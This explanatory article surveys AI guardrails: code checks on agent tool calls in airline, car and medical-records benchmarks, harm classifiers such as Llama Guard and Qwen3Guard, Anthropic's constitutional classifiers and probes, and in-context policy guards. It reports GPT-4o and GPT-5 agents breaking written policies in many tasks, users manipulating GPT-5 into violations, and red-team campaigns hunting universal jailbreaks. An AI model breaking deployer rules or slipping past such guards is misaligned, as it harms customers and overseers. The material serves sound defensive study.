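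Hong and colleagues considered writing rules for the benchmarks that lacked them, but the expected answers sometimes conflicted. In one task from a benchmark for sales software, the agent is supposed to refuse this question on privacy grounds: "Considering recent discussions, should this lead be considered qualified?" In another, it is supposed to answer an almost identical question, so no consistent rule could fit both tasks.

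All five benchmarks with general, verifiable rules test agents that do one kind of work, such as changing airline bookings. Rules are easier to list for these agents because they have few tools and tasks. A general assistant that can browse the web and run any program has far more ways to cause harm. The researchers still see a missed opportunity, because 20 of the 25 benchmarks for specialised agents lack general, verifiable rules.

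They then examined the rules for three agents in detail. The airline customer service agent in τ²-Bench and the in-car voice assistant in CAR-bench came with written policies. The medical records assistant in MedAgentBench did not, so the researchers used language models to write one. They removed statements that were not requirements on the agent's behaviour, such as a note that a user's profile contains an email address.

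| Benchmark | Requirements examined | Enforceable in code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| Total | 126 | 93 | 74% |

Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 (95%) needed only simple checks: API validation, schema constraints, user confirmation or response templates. The other five, all from MedAgentBench, needed either temporal logic, for rules that depend on earlier steps, or controls on the flow of information.

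The 74% is not a reliable estimate for businesses in general. It combines only three policies, and the one written by language models had the lowest share. For the two policies that came with their benchmarks, the combined figure is 86%. The researchers also selected benchmarks with verifiable rules, so a company with vaguer policies would probably have a lower share. But better programmers or other kinds of checks might enforce some rules that the researchers judged unenforceable.

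### The same rules in a prompt and in code

The researchers next tested the effect of putting the enforceable rules into code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 acted as the agents, and another language model played the customers, drivers or medical staff. Every agent received the full policy in its system prompt. In the guardrail condition, code also rejected any tool call that broke an enforceable rule.

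The tests included 50 airline tasks, 100 in-car tasks and 300 medical-records tasks. The medical agent worked under three conditions: with two general tools for sending web requests, with eight tools for specific jobs, and with those eight tools plus guardrails. The researchers implemented 23 medical rules as guardrails. They left out ten others that required specialist knowledge, such as the correct dosage units for different drugs, and one that the benchmark already enforced.

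To measure violations without guardrails, the researchers ran the same checks but only recorded forbidden actions instead of blocking them. When a check needed an extra argument, they briefly returned the agent to the point before the tool call, asked it for the argument, and then let the original run continue. The table shows how many tasks included at least one violation and how many the agent completed on its first attempt.

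| Test and agent | Violations with instructions alone | Completed with instructions alone | Completed with code as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5, two general tools | 39% | 64% | 67% |
| Medical records, GPT-5, eight specific tools | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The last column for medical records shows the same guardrail condition twice, since the researchers compared it with both sets of tools.

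With the code in place, violations of these rules necessarily fell to zero, because the code that detected a violation also blocked it. The figure does not cover rules that the researchers had not coded. The benchmark for cars includes a broader score for following the policy, judged partly by a language model, which rose from 0.83 to 0.97.

The violation rates may include some permitted actions, because the researchers counted a task as unsafe if the agent could not supply the extra information a check needed. They also could not classify 10% of GPT-5's airline tasks. The rates are still high, given that the agents had the rules in writing and that, apart from some in the airline tasks, the simulated customers were all using the agents for legitimate purposes.

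In a further test, users tried to manipulate GPT-5 into breaking a rule in 50 medical tasks. Without guardrails, it broke one in 62% of tasks with the specific tools and 78% with the general ones. The specific tools also reduced violations with ordinary users, from 39% to 23%, again without guardrails. These results support Koch's advice to limit an agent's tools first, although the agent completed slightly fewer tasks with the specific tools.

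GPT-5 broke far fewer of the airline's rules than the older GPT-4o, and newer models may do better still. But even a low violation rate may be too high for actions that nobody can reverse. An assistant that makes a million transfers a year and mishandles one in a thousand would get a thousand transfers wrong each year.

### Why blocking can help an agent finish

The agents completed more tasks with guardrails in every comparison. The increase was statistically significant for the car and for medical records with the same eight tools. The airline results could easily be chance, because GPT-4o completed six more of the 50 tasks and GPT-5 only one more. This is good evidence that these guardrails did not greatly reduce the agents' usefulness, but weaker evidence that they generally improve it.

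After reading records of the runs, Hong and colleagues offered a possible explanation. An agent without a guardrail may carry out a forbidden action and treat the task as finished. When there is a guardrail, the tool returns an error that names the broken rule and explains the refusal, so the agent can try something else.

Suppose the bank's assistant tries to send €1,500 to a new landlord without approval. If the guardrail only refuses, the assistant might tell the customer that the transfer is impossible. A message such as "Transfers above €1,000 to new recipients need staff approval; use `request_approval`" gives it a way to complete the transfer. Some of the airline's customers asked for things the policy forbids, such as refunds on non-refundable tickets. In those tasks, blocking the action may have been most of what the agent needed to succeed.

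The experiment did not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the interruption. Zhao and colleagues found that even deliberately corrupted warnings could make an agent safer, so an interruption may help just by making the agent reconsider. A test with the same guardrails but uninformative error messages would show how much the explanations contribute.

The results also differ from those of Choi and colleagues, whose text filter wrongly blocked many permitted requests. A text filter has to classify requests by their meaning, whereas a ticket ownership check compares two values, so it will block a permitted cancellation only if the rule or the data are wrong.

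Companies might shorten their prompts by deleting rules that code already enforces. This would save tokens and might help the model follow the remaining instructions. But an agent whose prompt omits a rule may waste a step on an action that the code rejects with an error message. Hong and colleagues kept the full policy in every prompt, so their experiment does not show whether deleting the enforced rules works better.

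### Rules that code cannot enforce

The other 26% of requirements, 33 in all, included four common kinds:

- Some govern tone and manner. A medical assistant may have to remain neutral and avoid offering medical judgments.
- Some forbid invented information. The airline's agent may provide only information that came from the user or its tools.
- Some prescribe a procedure. The airline's agent should collect the customer's details before the details of the trip.
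- Some depend on common sense. The airline's agent may offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it, but the policy does not define an explicit request.

Hong and colleagues suggest guard models for the rules that remain important, such as an LLM that looks for invented information.

Sometimes a company can change the rule or the system so that code alone can enforce the rule. The airline could enforce its booking procedure by dividing the work between two agents and starting the one that handles trips only after the other has collected the customer's details. This would guarantee the order, but the airline would have to rebuild the system.

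For compensation, the researchers suggest a narrower rule that blocks the compensation tools until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". A program can enforce this perfectly, but a customer who writes "You owe me for the hotel I had to book" would get nothing, even though most people would consider that an explicit request. The airline would have to decide whether certain enforcement is worth turning away such customers, which is the problem of policy fidelity that Koch describes.

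The bank's ban on personal investment advice presents the same choice. Code can withhold any tool that buys funds, so the assistant cannot invest a customer's money. It can also block the names of the bank's funds, though customers would then get no factual answers about them. Neither measure would catch "I'd put the €10,000 into shares if I were you", so the bank still needs a guard model to recognise advice from its meaning.

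## Classifiers trained on a fixed list of harms

Most guard models are harm classifiers. They learn to recognise forbidden text from examples that people or other models have labelled safe or unsafe. The labels follow a harm taxonomy, a fixed list of categories such as violence, privacy and self-harm.

### How Meta built Llama Guard

Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023. Developers could already use tools made for moderating online posts, but those tools did not distinguish between a user's question and an AI system's answer. A bank needs this distinction because a customer may ask how thieves copy cards, but the assistant should not reply with instructions.

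Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, describe how they made the model:

1. They wrote a taxonomy with six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Each came with guidelines on what counts as a violation.
2. They took opening messages from an Anthropic dataset and had one of Meta's own models answer them. Some answers complied with the request and others refused.
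3. Meta's red team, the staff who test models by attacking them, labelled every message and answer as safe or unsafe and recorded the category. This produced 13,997 labelled pairs.
4. They fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on three quarters of the pairs and kept the rest for testing.

The finished model receives the list of categories, a conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant. It outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories violated. A language model assigns a probability to every word it could write next, so software can use the probability that the output starts with "unsafe" as a score.

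The examples were unevenly spread across the categories. Criminal planning had 3,915 of the messages, but suicide and self-harm had only 89, of which about 67 would have gone into training. A category can therefore be on a classifier's list even though the classifier was trained on very few examples of it.

### Moving the threshold

The deployer turns the score into a verdict with a simple rule:

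block if p(unsafe) ≥ t

p(unsafe) is the classifier's score for the text, between 0 and 1, and t is the threshold. The table applies three thresholds to invented scores for six messages to the bank's assistant.

| Customer's message | Forbidden? | Score | t = 0.90 | t = 0.70 | t = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Write a text that looks like it's from the tax office and asks for card details." | Yes | 0.96 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
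| "Can I open an account with my cousin's passport without telling him?" | Yes | 0.71 | Missed | Blocked | Blocked |
| "Word this receipt so my tenant won't realise he can have his deposit back." | Yes | 0.38 | Missed | Missed | Blocked |
| "How do thieves copy cards? Someone has used mine." | No | 0.64 | Allowed | Allowed | Wrongly blocked |
| "My brother stole my card. How do I cancel it?" | No | 0.45 | Allowed | Allowed | Wrongly blocked |
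| "When does the branch close on Friday?" | No | 0.01 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.30 reduces missed violations from two to none, but raises wrongful blocks from none to two. No threshold gets all six messages right, because both messages from customers with card trouble score higher than the dishonest landlord's, and separating them would require a better classifier.

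Scores from different guard models are not interchangeable, partly because they depend on the mix of training examples. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3Guard model began to treat some borderline cases as safe after its developers doubled the proportion of safe training examples. A bank that switches guard models should therefore choose its threshold again.

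The threshold can also vary by category. *YuFeng-XGuard* (Alibaba-AAIG, 2026) introduces another Alibaba model, whose first output token names a category. The software blocks the text only if that category's probability reaches the threshold set for it. The bank could set a low threshold for fraud, where a miss is expensive, and a high one for insults.

### Current guard models and their scores

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists Llama Guard 4, from April 2025, as the company's latest safeguard model. It has 12 billion parameters, reads both images and text, and uses 14 categories of harm. Thirteen come from a taxonomy by the industry group MLCommons, and Meta added one for the abuse of tools that run code. In Meta's own tests, reported in the model card *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the model caught 69% of unsafe answers in English and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. Across seven other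 languages, it caught 43% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 3% of safe ones, so a bank with customers in several countries would need to test each language separately.

Qwen3Guard, from October 2025, covers nine categories and up to 119 languages. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", it has a third label, "controversial", for content that some deployers would accept and others would not. To find such content, the developers split their training data in half. They trained a strict model and a loose one on each half, then used both to label the other half. They labeled an example "controversial" when the two models disagreed. A deployer can run the finished model in strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe.

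Test results for guard models usually use the F1 score, which combines the share of violations that a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 100. On Aegis, one of the public tests, the largest Qwen3Guard scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, it did better in loose mode, scoring 82.8 compared with 68.9 in strict mode. The results differed because the people who labelled the two tests had different standards for what counts as a violation.

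The developers report an average of 90.0 on English messages, but that figure uses the better-scoring mode for each test. A deployer has to choose a mode in advance, and either mode alone averages about 86.

YuFeng-XGuard, from January 2026, divides harm into 9 dimensions and 28 categories. Its developers trained it on 2.8 million examples and compared it with other guard models on ten tests of users' messages and seven of models' answers. The table gives average F1 scores from that comparison.

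| Guard model | Users' messages | Models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8 billion parameters | 82.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion, loose mode | 78.1 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion, strict mode | 77.7 | 83.6 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 73.6 | 72.8 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 68.1 | 67.9 |

YuFeng-XGuard's lead on users' messages comes almost entirely from two of the ten tests. One is S-Eval, which supplied YuFeng-XGuard's taxonomy and part of its training data, so that test favors it. The other consists largely of harmless prompts that look dangerous, and avoiding wrongful blocks on these is a real advantage. YuFeng-XGuard scored 41.9 on this second test, while Qwen3Guard scored 21.5 in loose mode and 10.0 in strict mode. On the other eight tests, YuFeng-XGuard averages 86.7, barely ahead of Qwen3Guard's 85.9 in loose mode and behind the 87.2 of PolyGuard, another guard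 model in the comparison.

Meta leaves competing models out of its own results because they typically follow different safety policies, which it believes prevents direct comparison. The objection is sound, because a low score may only mean that the model has no category for the content, as in the financial tests by Gehrmann and colleagues. The omission is also convenient for Meta, whose model scores poorly in other developers' comparisons.

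### What a taxonomy includes and leaves out

The bank could compare each taxonomy with its own policy before looking at any scores. The table shows this comparison for the bank's four original rules and its later rule on competitors.

| Bank's rule | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard | YuFeng-XGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personal investment advice | Covers specialised financial advice | No category | Covers unlicensed, speculative or high-risk advice |
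| Nothing about other customers | Privacy | Personal information | Personal privacy |
| No help with fraud | Non-violent crimes | Non-violent illegal acts | Property infringement and economic crimes |
| Staff approval for large transfers | No category | No category | No category |
| No mention of competitors | No category | No category | No category |

All three cover privacy and fraud, which most deployers care about. They differ on investment advice, and neither of the two that mention it matches the bank's rule. YuFeng-XGuard's category might not cover a cautious recommendation from a licensed bank, even though the bank's policy forbids such recommendations. Llama Guard 4's might cover financial guidance that another bank is licensed to give and wants its assistant to offer. Deployers can describe new categories to some of these models in text, but the models' training examples still follow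 the original list.

A taxonomy also contains moral and political judgments. For example, a counsellor might reasonably disagree with the rule in the 2023 Llama Guard guidelines that, if someone expresses an intention to harm themselves, any reply without links to health resources is a violation, "even if entirely supportive".

Qwen3Guard's "Politically Sensitive Topics" category covers deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures. Llama Guard 4 has narrower categories for false information about how elections work and for defamation of living people. YuFeng-XGuard's list includes incitement to "illegal assemblies", so a call for a peaceful march could count as a harm in a country that bans protests.

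These disagreements affect the training data too. *YuFeng-XGuard* describes combining examples from many public datasets and relabelling them under one taxonomy. Some labels changed from safe to unsafe or the reverse, and the developers filtered out some of those examples, about 10% of the data. Filtering makes the labels more consistent, but it cannot show which dataset was right.

Judging some categories also requires facts that the text does not contain. Meta warns that defamation, intellectual property and election information may require up-to-date knowledge to judge, and recommends more complex systems where these categories matter most.

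### Training data from a written constitution

People need time to collect and label thousands of conversations, which is a problem when a new danger appears. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic generated most of the examples with language models. The researchers wanted to stop people from using Anthropic's Claude models to learn how to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

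1. The researchers write a constitution, which lists permitted and restricted content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, explaining the properties of household chemicals is permitted, and acquiring restricted chemicals is not.
2. A language model that has not learned to refuse harmful requests writes questions and answers for each item on the list.
3. Software translates, rewords and disguises these examples, and a language model invents further attacks. The classifier can then learn to recognise the same content in many forms.
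4. The researchers add ordinary harmless conversations and fine-tune two classifiers, one for users' messages and one for Claude's answers.

The permitted list matters as much as the restricted one, because without it a classifier might learn to treat all chemistry as dangerous. If the danger changes, the researchers can edit the constitution and generate new data.

The classifier for answers updates its score after every token and stops the answer once the score passes the threshold. Users can therefore read an answer as Claude writes it, instead of waiting for a check at the end.

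Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on nearly every forbidden question in a subject. The researchers offered up to $15,000 for one. No participant got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed, but only because a fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

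The prototype was far too strict for real use, since it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. For a later version, covering only chemical weapons, the researchers expanded the permitted list and used smaller models. They also changed how they set the thresholds, choosing the pair that caught the most attacks while keeping wrongful blocks in public datasets within fixed limits. In conversations with several turns, for example, wrongful blocks could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points.

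In automated tests, this version refused over 95% of attacks of kinds left out of its training data, while Claude without the classifiers refused 14%. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. The researchers did not repeat the human test on this version, so the system that faced thousands of hours of attacks is not the one that added so few refusals.

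### Probes inside the guarded model

A separate guard model has to process the whole conversation again, which accounts for much of the cost. A probe avoids this by using the guarded model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token. The usual kind is a linear probe:

p(unsafe) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results and adds b. The function σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.

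Anthropic's successor to the 2025 system relies on such a probe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token. But a probe requires access to the model's internals, so a bank that rents a closed model would need the supplier to provide one.

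In the new system, the probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate classifier. That classifier reads the answer together with the user's message, because an answer can look harmless on its own. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. In tests on past attacks, combining a probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers, probably because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes.

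Because the probe passes cases on instead of blocking them, its threshold can be low. A false alarm at this stage uses some computing time, but the user notices nothing if the combined score clears the exchange.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

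| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for messages and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

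The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier for the whole exchange, which is a convincing reduction. It refused only one request in 2,000 when the researchers ran it on real traffic in December 2025. It also withstood about 1,700 hours of human attacks without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, so the same system has now both passed a strong human test and shown a low refusal rate.

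Its security advantage over the two-classifier version is less certain. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the two-classifier version's rate, they would have found about 1.7, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Experts outside the main test programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

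A bank's own filters would probably have a refusal rate above 0.05%. Ordinary chatbot conversations rarely come near the subject of nerve agents, but bank customers talk about savings and investments all the time, so a filter for investment advice would face many more borderline cases.

### A new model with an old threshold

A probe's weights and threshold are fitted to one version of the guarded model. If the supplier updates the model, its activations change, and the probe's scores may change too. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured this effect in publicly available models. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with its next release without changing the probe or its threshold.

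The researchers made 18 comparisons across 16 updates. The rate of wrongful flags at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons, most of which involved replacing a base model with a version trained to follow instructions. In the other nine, mostly between models that already followed instructions, the rate at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The researchers also presented the prompts differently in the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

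The largest increase came with an update to the model Mistral 7B, after which the probe wrongly flagged 15.12% of harmless prompts, up from 1.01%. If the bank's assistant received 100,000 harmless messages a day, it would block about 15,000 of them instead of about 1,000. The probe also caught more harmful prompts, 79% instead of 40%, as it would if someone had lowered the threshold.

A different Mistral update had the opposite effect, reducing the share of harmful prompts caught from 74% to 37%. Customers complain when a guardrail blocks them, but this failure is harder to notice because the swindlers who get through don't report it.

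AUROC, a common quality measure, would have missed both changes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Among the bank's six messages above, the forbidden message scores higher in seven of the nine pairs of a forbidden and an allowed message, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. Suppose an update raised all six scores without changing their order, and the question about copied cards went from 0.64 to 0.72. The AUROC would still be 0.78, but a threshold of 0.70 would now block that customer's question. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons.

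The repair takes little work. The deployer keeps a set of harmless prompts, scores them again with the updated model, and moves the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of them. In all nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report this repair, it brought the rate of wrongful flags back to within about 2% of its target on average. It may not restore the old detection rate, however. After the Mistral update with the largest increase, the repaired probe caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update.

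The stored prompts also need protection. When the researchers added ten high-scoring harmful prompts to a set of 1,000, those ten filled the whole 1% allowance, and the new threshold was above the score of every harmless prompt. The probe then caught fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

Shire and Kim studied their own probes on fairly small open models, not any company's product. But the test they recommend is simple enough for any deployer with a probe to run. After every update, the deployer should measure wrongful flags and detection at the threshold it actually uses.

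### Retraining as new threats appear

People find new ways to misuse a guarded model even if the model itself stays the same. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor retrains a small guard model (1.7 billion parameters) that its customers already use. Sangfor's staff used to collect examples, label them and retrain the model by hand, which took 40 to 90 hours for each new threat.

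Since April 2026 software has done most of this work. Some threats disguise a familiar harm in a new form, such as role-play. Others are harms that the taxonomy never covered, such as help with gambling, which a bank might notice in its own traffic. The software also looks for groups of at least 30 conversations that differ from the training data. Once staff confirm a threat, retraining proceeds as follows:

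1. Language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples. For gambling, the harmless ones stay on the same subject, such as advice on how to stop, so that the guard model does not learn to block the topic itself.
2. The software checks the labels and runs the current guard model on each example eight times. It keeps every example that the model gets wrong or is unsure about, and some of the easy ones.
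3. It trains a new model on these examples and everything kept from earlier rounds.
4. The new model goes into use if its F1 score on the new threat is at least 95 and its score on any earlier threat has fallen by no more than 5 points. Otherwise it gets further training or new examples.

The whole process takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The table compares Sangfor's original model with the versions retrained for two of the threats.

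| Threat | Violations caught before | Caught after | Wrongful blocks before | Wrongful blocks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 42.6% | 98.9% | 17.8% | 1.5% |
| Requests disguised as role-play | 97.4% | 97.7% | 66.9% | 1.7% |

The original model missed most requests for help with gambling, but it blocked nearly all role-play messages, harmless or not. It would have looked excellent on role-play if the researchers had counted only the attacks it caught. The easy training examples also mattered. When the researchers trained only on the difficult ones, the gambling version caught 89.9% of violations and wrongly blocked 8.8% of harmless messages.

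From April to June 2026, Sangfor faced 15 new threats, and the automated process handled 14. The other involved attacks in a language with little training text, and staff took over after the process failed twice. After six rounds, the model's scores on six general tests were between 0.2 points lower and 3 points higher than at the start, so training on new threats had not made it forget old ones.

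Ming and colleagues also tested other companies' guard models on the new threats. On false claims about territorial sovereignty, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.9, YuFeng-XGuard 10.6 and the largest Qwen3Guard 21.2, while Sangfor's retrained model scored 99.1. The gap is weak evidence about the quality of the other models, because what counts as a false claim about territory depends on which borders the labeller accepts, and Sangfor had trained its model on its own view of those borders.

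The 16 to 24 hours also exclude the time before anyone notices a threat, when the guardrail may be letting it through. The process handles only single messages and single exchanges, so it would not learn from a fraud that unfolds over a long conversation. It also still has to wait for staff to confirm each threat. Sangfor keeps this step because an attacker who could add examples directly to the training data might teach the guard model to let attacks pass.

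## Guard models that read the policy at run time

A deployer can also give its rules to the guard model as text, along with each conversation. The guard model checks the conversation against the rules and returns either a verdict or the rules that the conversation breaks. Researchers call rules supplied this way an in-context policy, because they are part of the context that the model processes before it answers.

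The method covers both the business and research definitions of guardrails, since one guard model can enforce a ban on mentioning competitors and a ban on helping with fraud in the same way. It also makes rules easier to change. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a classifier trained on a fixed taxonomy has to be retrained when the rules change. With an in-context policy, the bank only has to edit a sentence.

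### A three-rule policy with an exception

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, define the task formally. A policy P is a list of K rules:

P = {r₁, r₂, …, rₖ}

The guard model receives the policy P and a conversation C, and predicts V, the set of rules that C violates. V may be empty or contain several rules. A yes-or-no verdict records only whether V contains at least one rule.

Rules can also change each other's effect. Suppose the bank gives its guard model this policy:

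1. The assistant gives no personal investment advice.
2. The assistant discloses nothing about other customers.
3. Before a payment, rule 2 does not cover the recipient's name. The assistant may confirm the name but must reveal nothing else about the recipient.

A customer who is about to pay €400 for a used bicycle asks, "Does this account really belong to Marta Ruiz?" Ruiz also banks there, and the assistant answers, "Yes, it does." The guard model should reason as follows:

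- The answer does not concern investments, so it complies with rule 1.
- The answer reveals who owns an account, so it appears to break rule 2. The provisional set is {2}.
- The customer is about to make a payment and the answer only confirms a name, so rule 3 lifts the ban. The final set is empty, and the customer receives the answer.

If the assistant had added "and she has €4,310 in it", the correct set would be {2, 3}, because the exception does not cover balances and rule 3 forbids revealing anything else. A guard model that returned only {2} would still give the right yes-or-no verdict.

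### DynaGuard: training on thousands of policies

In September 2025, researchers at the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One released a guard model trained to follow policies it had never seen. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, describe how they made it:

1. They wrote about 500 rules by hand and used language models to expand them to 5,000. Examples include "Do not give discounts" and a requirement to obtain the user's consent before adding to a database.
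2. They combined the rules into 40,000 policies and had language models write conversations that followed or broke them.
3. GPT-4o labelled each conversation one rule at a time, because language models judge single rules best. DynaGuard has the harder job of judging the whole policy at once.
4. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 40,000 of these examples and 40,000 from existing safety datasets. About a third of the examples included written reasoning before the verdict.
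5. They then used reinforcement learning on 11,000 examples. The model produced several answers to each case, and training favoured those that earned more than the group's average reward.

The researchers tested the DynaGuard models on DynaBench, a set of 543 conversations that people helped to write, with rules that do not appear in the training data. Half of its policies have ten rules or more, and the longest has 91. The largest DynaGuard model, with 8 billion parameters, had an F1 score of 73.1, slightly higher than OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini at 70.1. Llama Guard 3 scored 13.1, even though the researchers had added policy violations to its list of categories.

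Most of the improvement came from the new training data. A smaller model scored 33.3 on DynaBench when trained only on safety datasets and 75.4 when trained only on company-style policies. On WildGuard, a conventional safety test, the safety-trained version did better, scoring 79.6 against 68.0. Learning to recognise harm evidently does not teach a model to apply a company's rules, or vice versa.

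DynaGuard can also explain a violation so that the guarded model can correct its answer. Hoover and colleagues tested this with Ministral-8B, a small general-purpose model. Its accuracy on an instruction-following test rose from 57.3% to 63.8% when it revised its answers using DynaGuard's explanations. Three other guard models produced no improvement.

### gpt-oss-safeguard: writing a policy for a model

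OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as two downloadable models, with about 120 billion and about 20 billion parameters. The deployer supplies a policy and some content, and the model writes out its reasoning before giving a conclusion. OpenAI had developed the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts.

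OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends dividing a policy into instructions, definitions, criteria and examples near the boundary. The bank could write its rule on investment advice like this:

> **Instructions:** Return 1 if the assistant's answer breaks this policy and 0 if it does not.
>
> **Definition:** Personal investment advice tells a particular customer what to buy, sell or hold.
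>
> **Violates:** Any such advice, including hints and comparisons that favour one investment.
>
> **Does not violate:** Facts about the bank's own savings accounts, including their interest rates.
>
> **Examples:** "I'd put the €10,000 into shares if I were you" (1). "Our savings account pays 2.3%" (0).

This format has room for exceptions, such as the harmless question about savings accounts, whereas the definitions of Amazon's denied topics should not contain any. The guide advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and tells deployers to state which rule wins when two conflict. Early testing suggests that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, although the model can handle about 10,000. Adding more policies to the same prompt reduces accuracy by a small but meaningful amount. The bank would therefore do better to write a short policy for the assistant than to paste in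 its staff handbook.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tested the models on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was correct in 46.3% of cases and the smaller one in 43.6%. The general-purpose model that OpenAI adapted to make the larger one was correct in 32.5%, so the extra training helped considerably. Safety Reasoner did best, with 52.2%.

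OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Gpt-oss-safeguard is also slow and expensive to run on all content. For its own services, OpenAI uses small classifiers to pick out relevant content before Safety Reasoner examines it. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of the computing power in some launches.

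Given these limits, the bank might do better to use a trained classifier for fraud and a written policy for the rule on competitors. It probably has enough past fraud cases to train a classifier, but few examples of its assistant naming competitors.

The bank should also be careful with the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI warns can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy supplied. The reasoning may help an engineer find an ambiguous rule, but it is not a reliable record of why the guard model blocked a message.

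### Policy-as-Prompt: extracting the rules from documents

Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, propose using language models to write the policy by extracting it from documents a company already has, such as product requirements, technical designs and code.

A language model first finds sentences that contain rules. It sorts them into permitted inputs, forbidden inputs, permitted outputs and forbidden outputs, and another model checks the result. The system then adds examples, links each rule to its source, and turns the rules into two prompts, one for checking messages and one for checking answers. Security engineers review the prompts. An existing language model then uses them, so the method requires no training.

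Kholkar and Ahuja, who work at the data-storage company Pure Storage, tested the method on a human-resources application and a security-operations application. Security engineers wrote reference policies for comparison. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3% of the reference rules for human resources and 19.4% for security operations.

Kholkar and Ahuja then tested the finished prompts on 100 inputs and 100 outputs for each application. With GPT-4o as the guard model, 68% to 73% of the verdicts were correct. They consider this useful as a first line of defence that blocks anything the policy does not permit. But more than a quarter of the verdicts were wrong, which would be too many for a bank to let the model block messages without a second check.

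The missing rules are a greater concern. The engineers approved both policies after small changes, but reviewers can correct a badly worded rule more easily than they can notice a missing one. A bank using this method should therefore compare the draft with its own list of rules.

### When the rules change places

A guard model can receive a policy and still base its verdicts mostly on what it learned in training. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested for this in two ways. They shuffled the policy's rules, which should not change any verdict. For conversations that broke a rule, they also deleted that rule from the policy, which should change the verdict from "unsafe" to "safe".

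| Guard model | Accuracy, original order | Average accuracy, shuffled | Verdict changed after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard, 8 billion parameters | 81.7% | 74.2% | 36% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 75.6% | 72.8% | 64% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, with written reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 82% |

DynaGuard lost 7.4 percentage points when the order of the rules changed, the largest drop among the models tested. It also kept flagging most of the conversations after the relevant rule was removed. If the bank dropped its ban on mentioning competitors, a guard model with this weakness might keep blocking their names. The general-purpose Qwen3 model did better on both tests when it wrote out its reasoning, but each verdict then took seconds instead of a fraction of a second.

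Li and colleagues built a model called Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG) to get the benefit of reasoning without the delay. It replaces written reasoning with ten internal steps that produce no text, then names the broken rules. They varied the policy lists during training so that the model could not rely on a rule's position. LPG averaged 0.75 seconds per case, compared with 8.4 seconds for the reasoning version of Qwen3.

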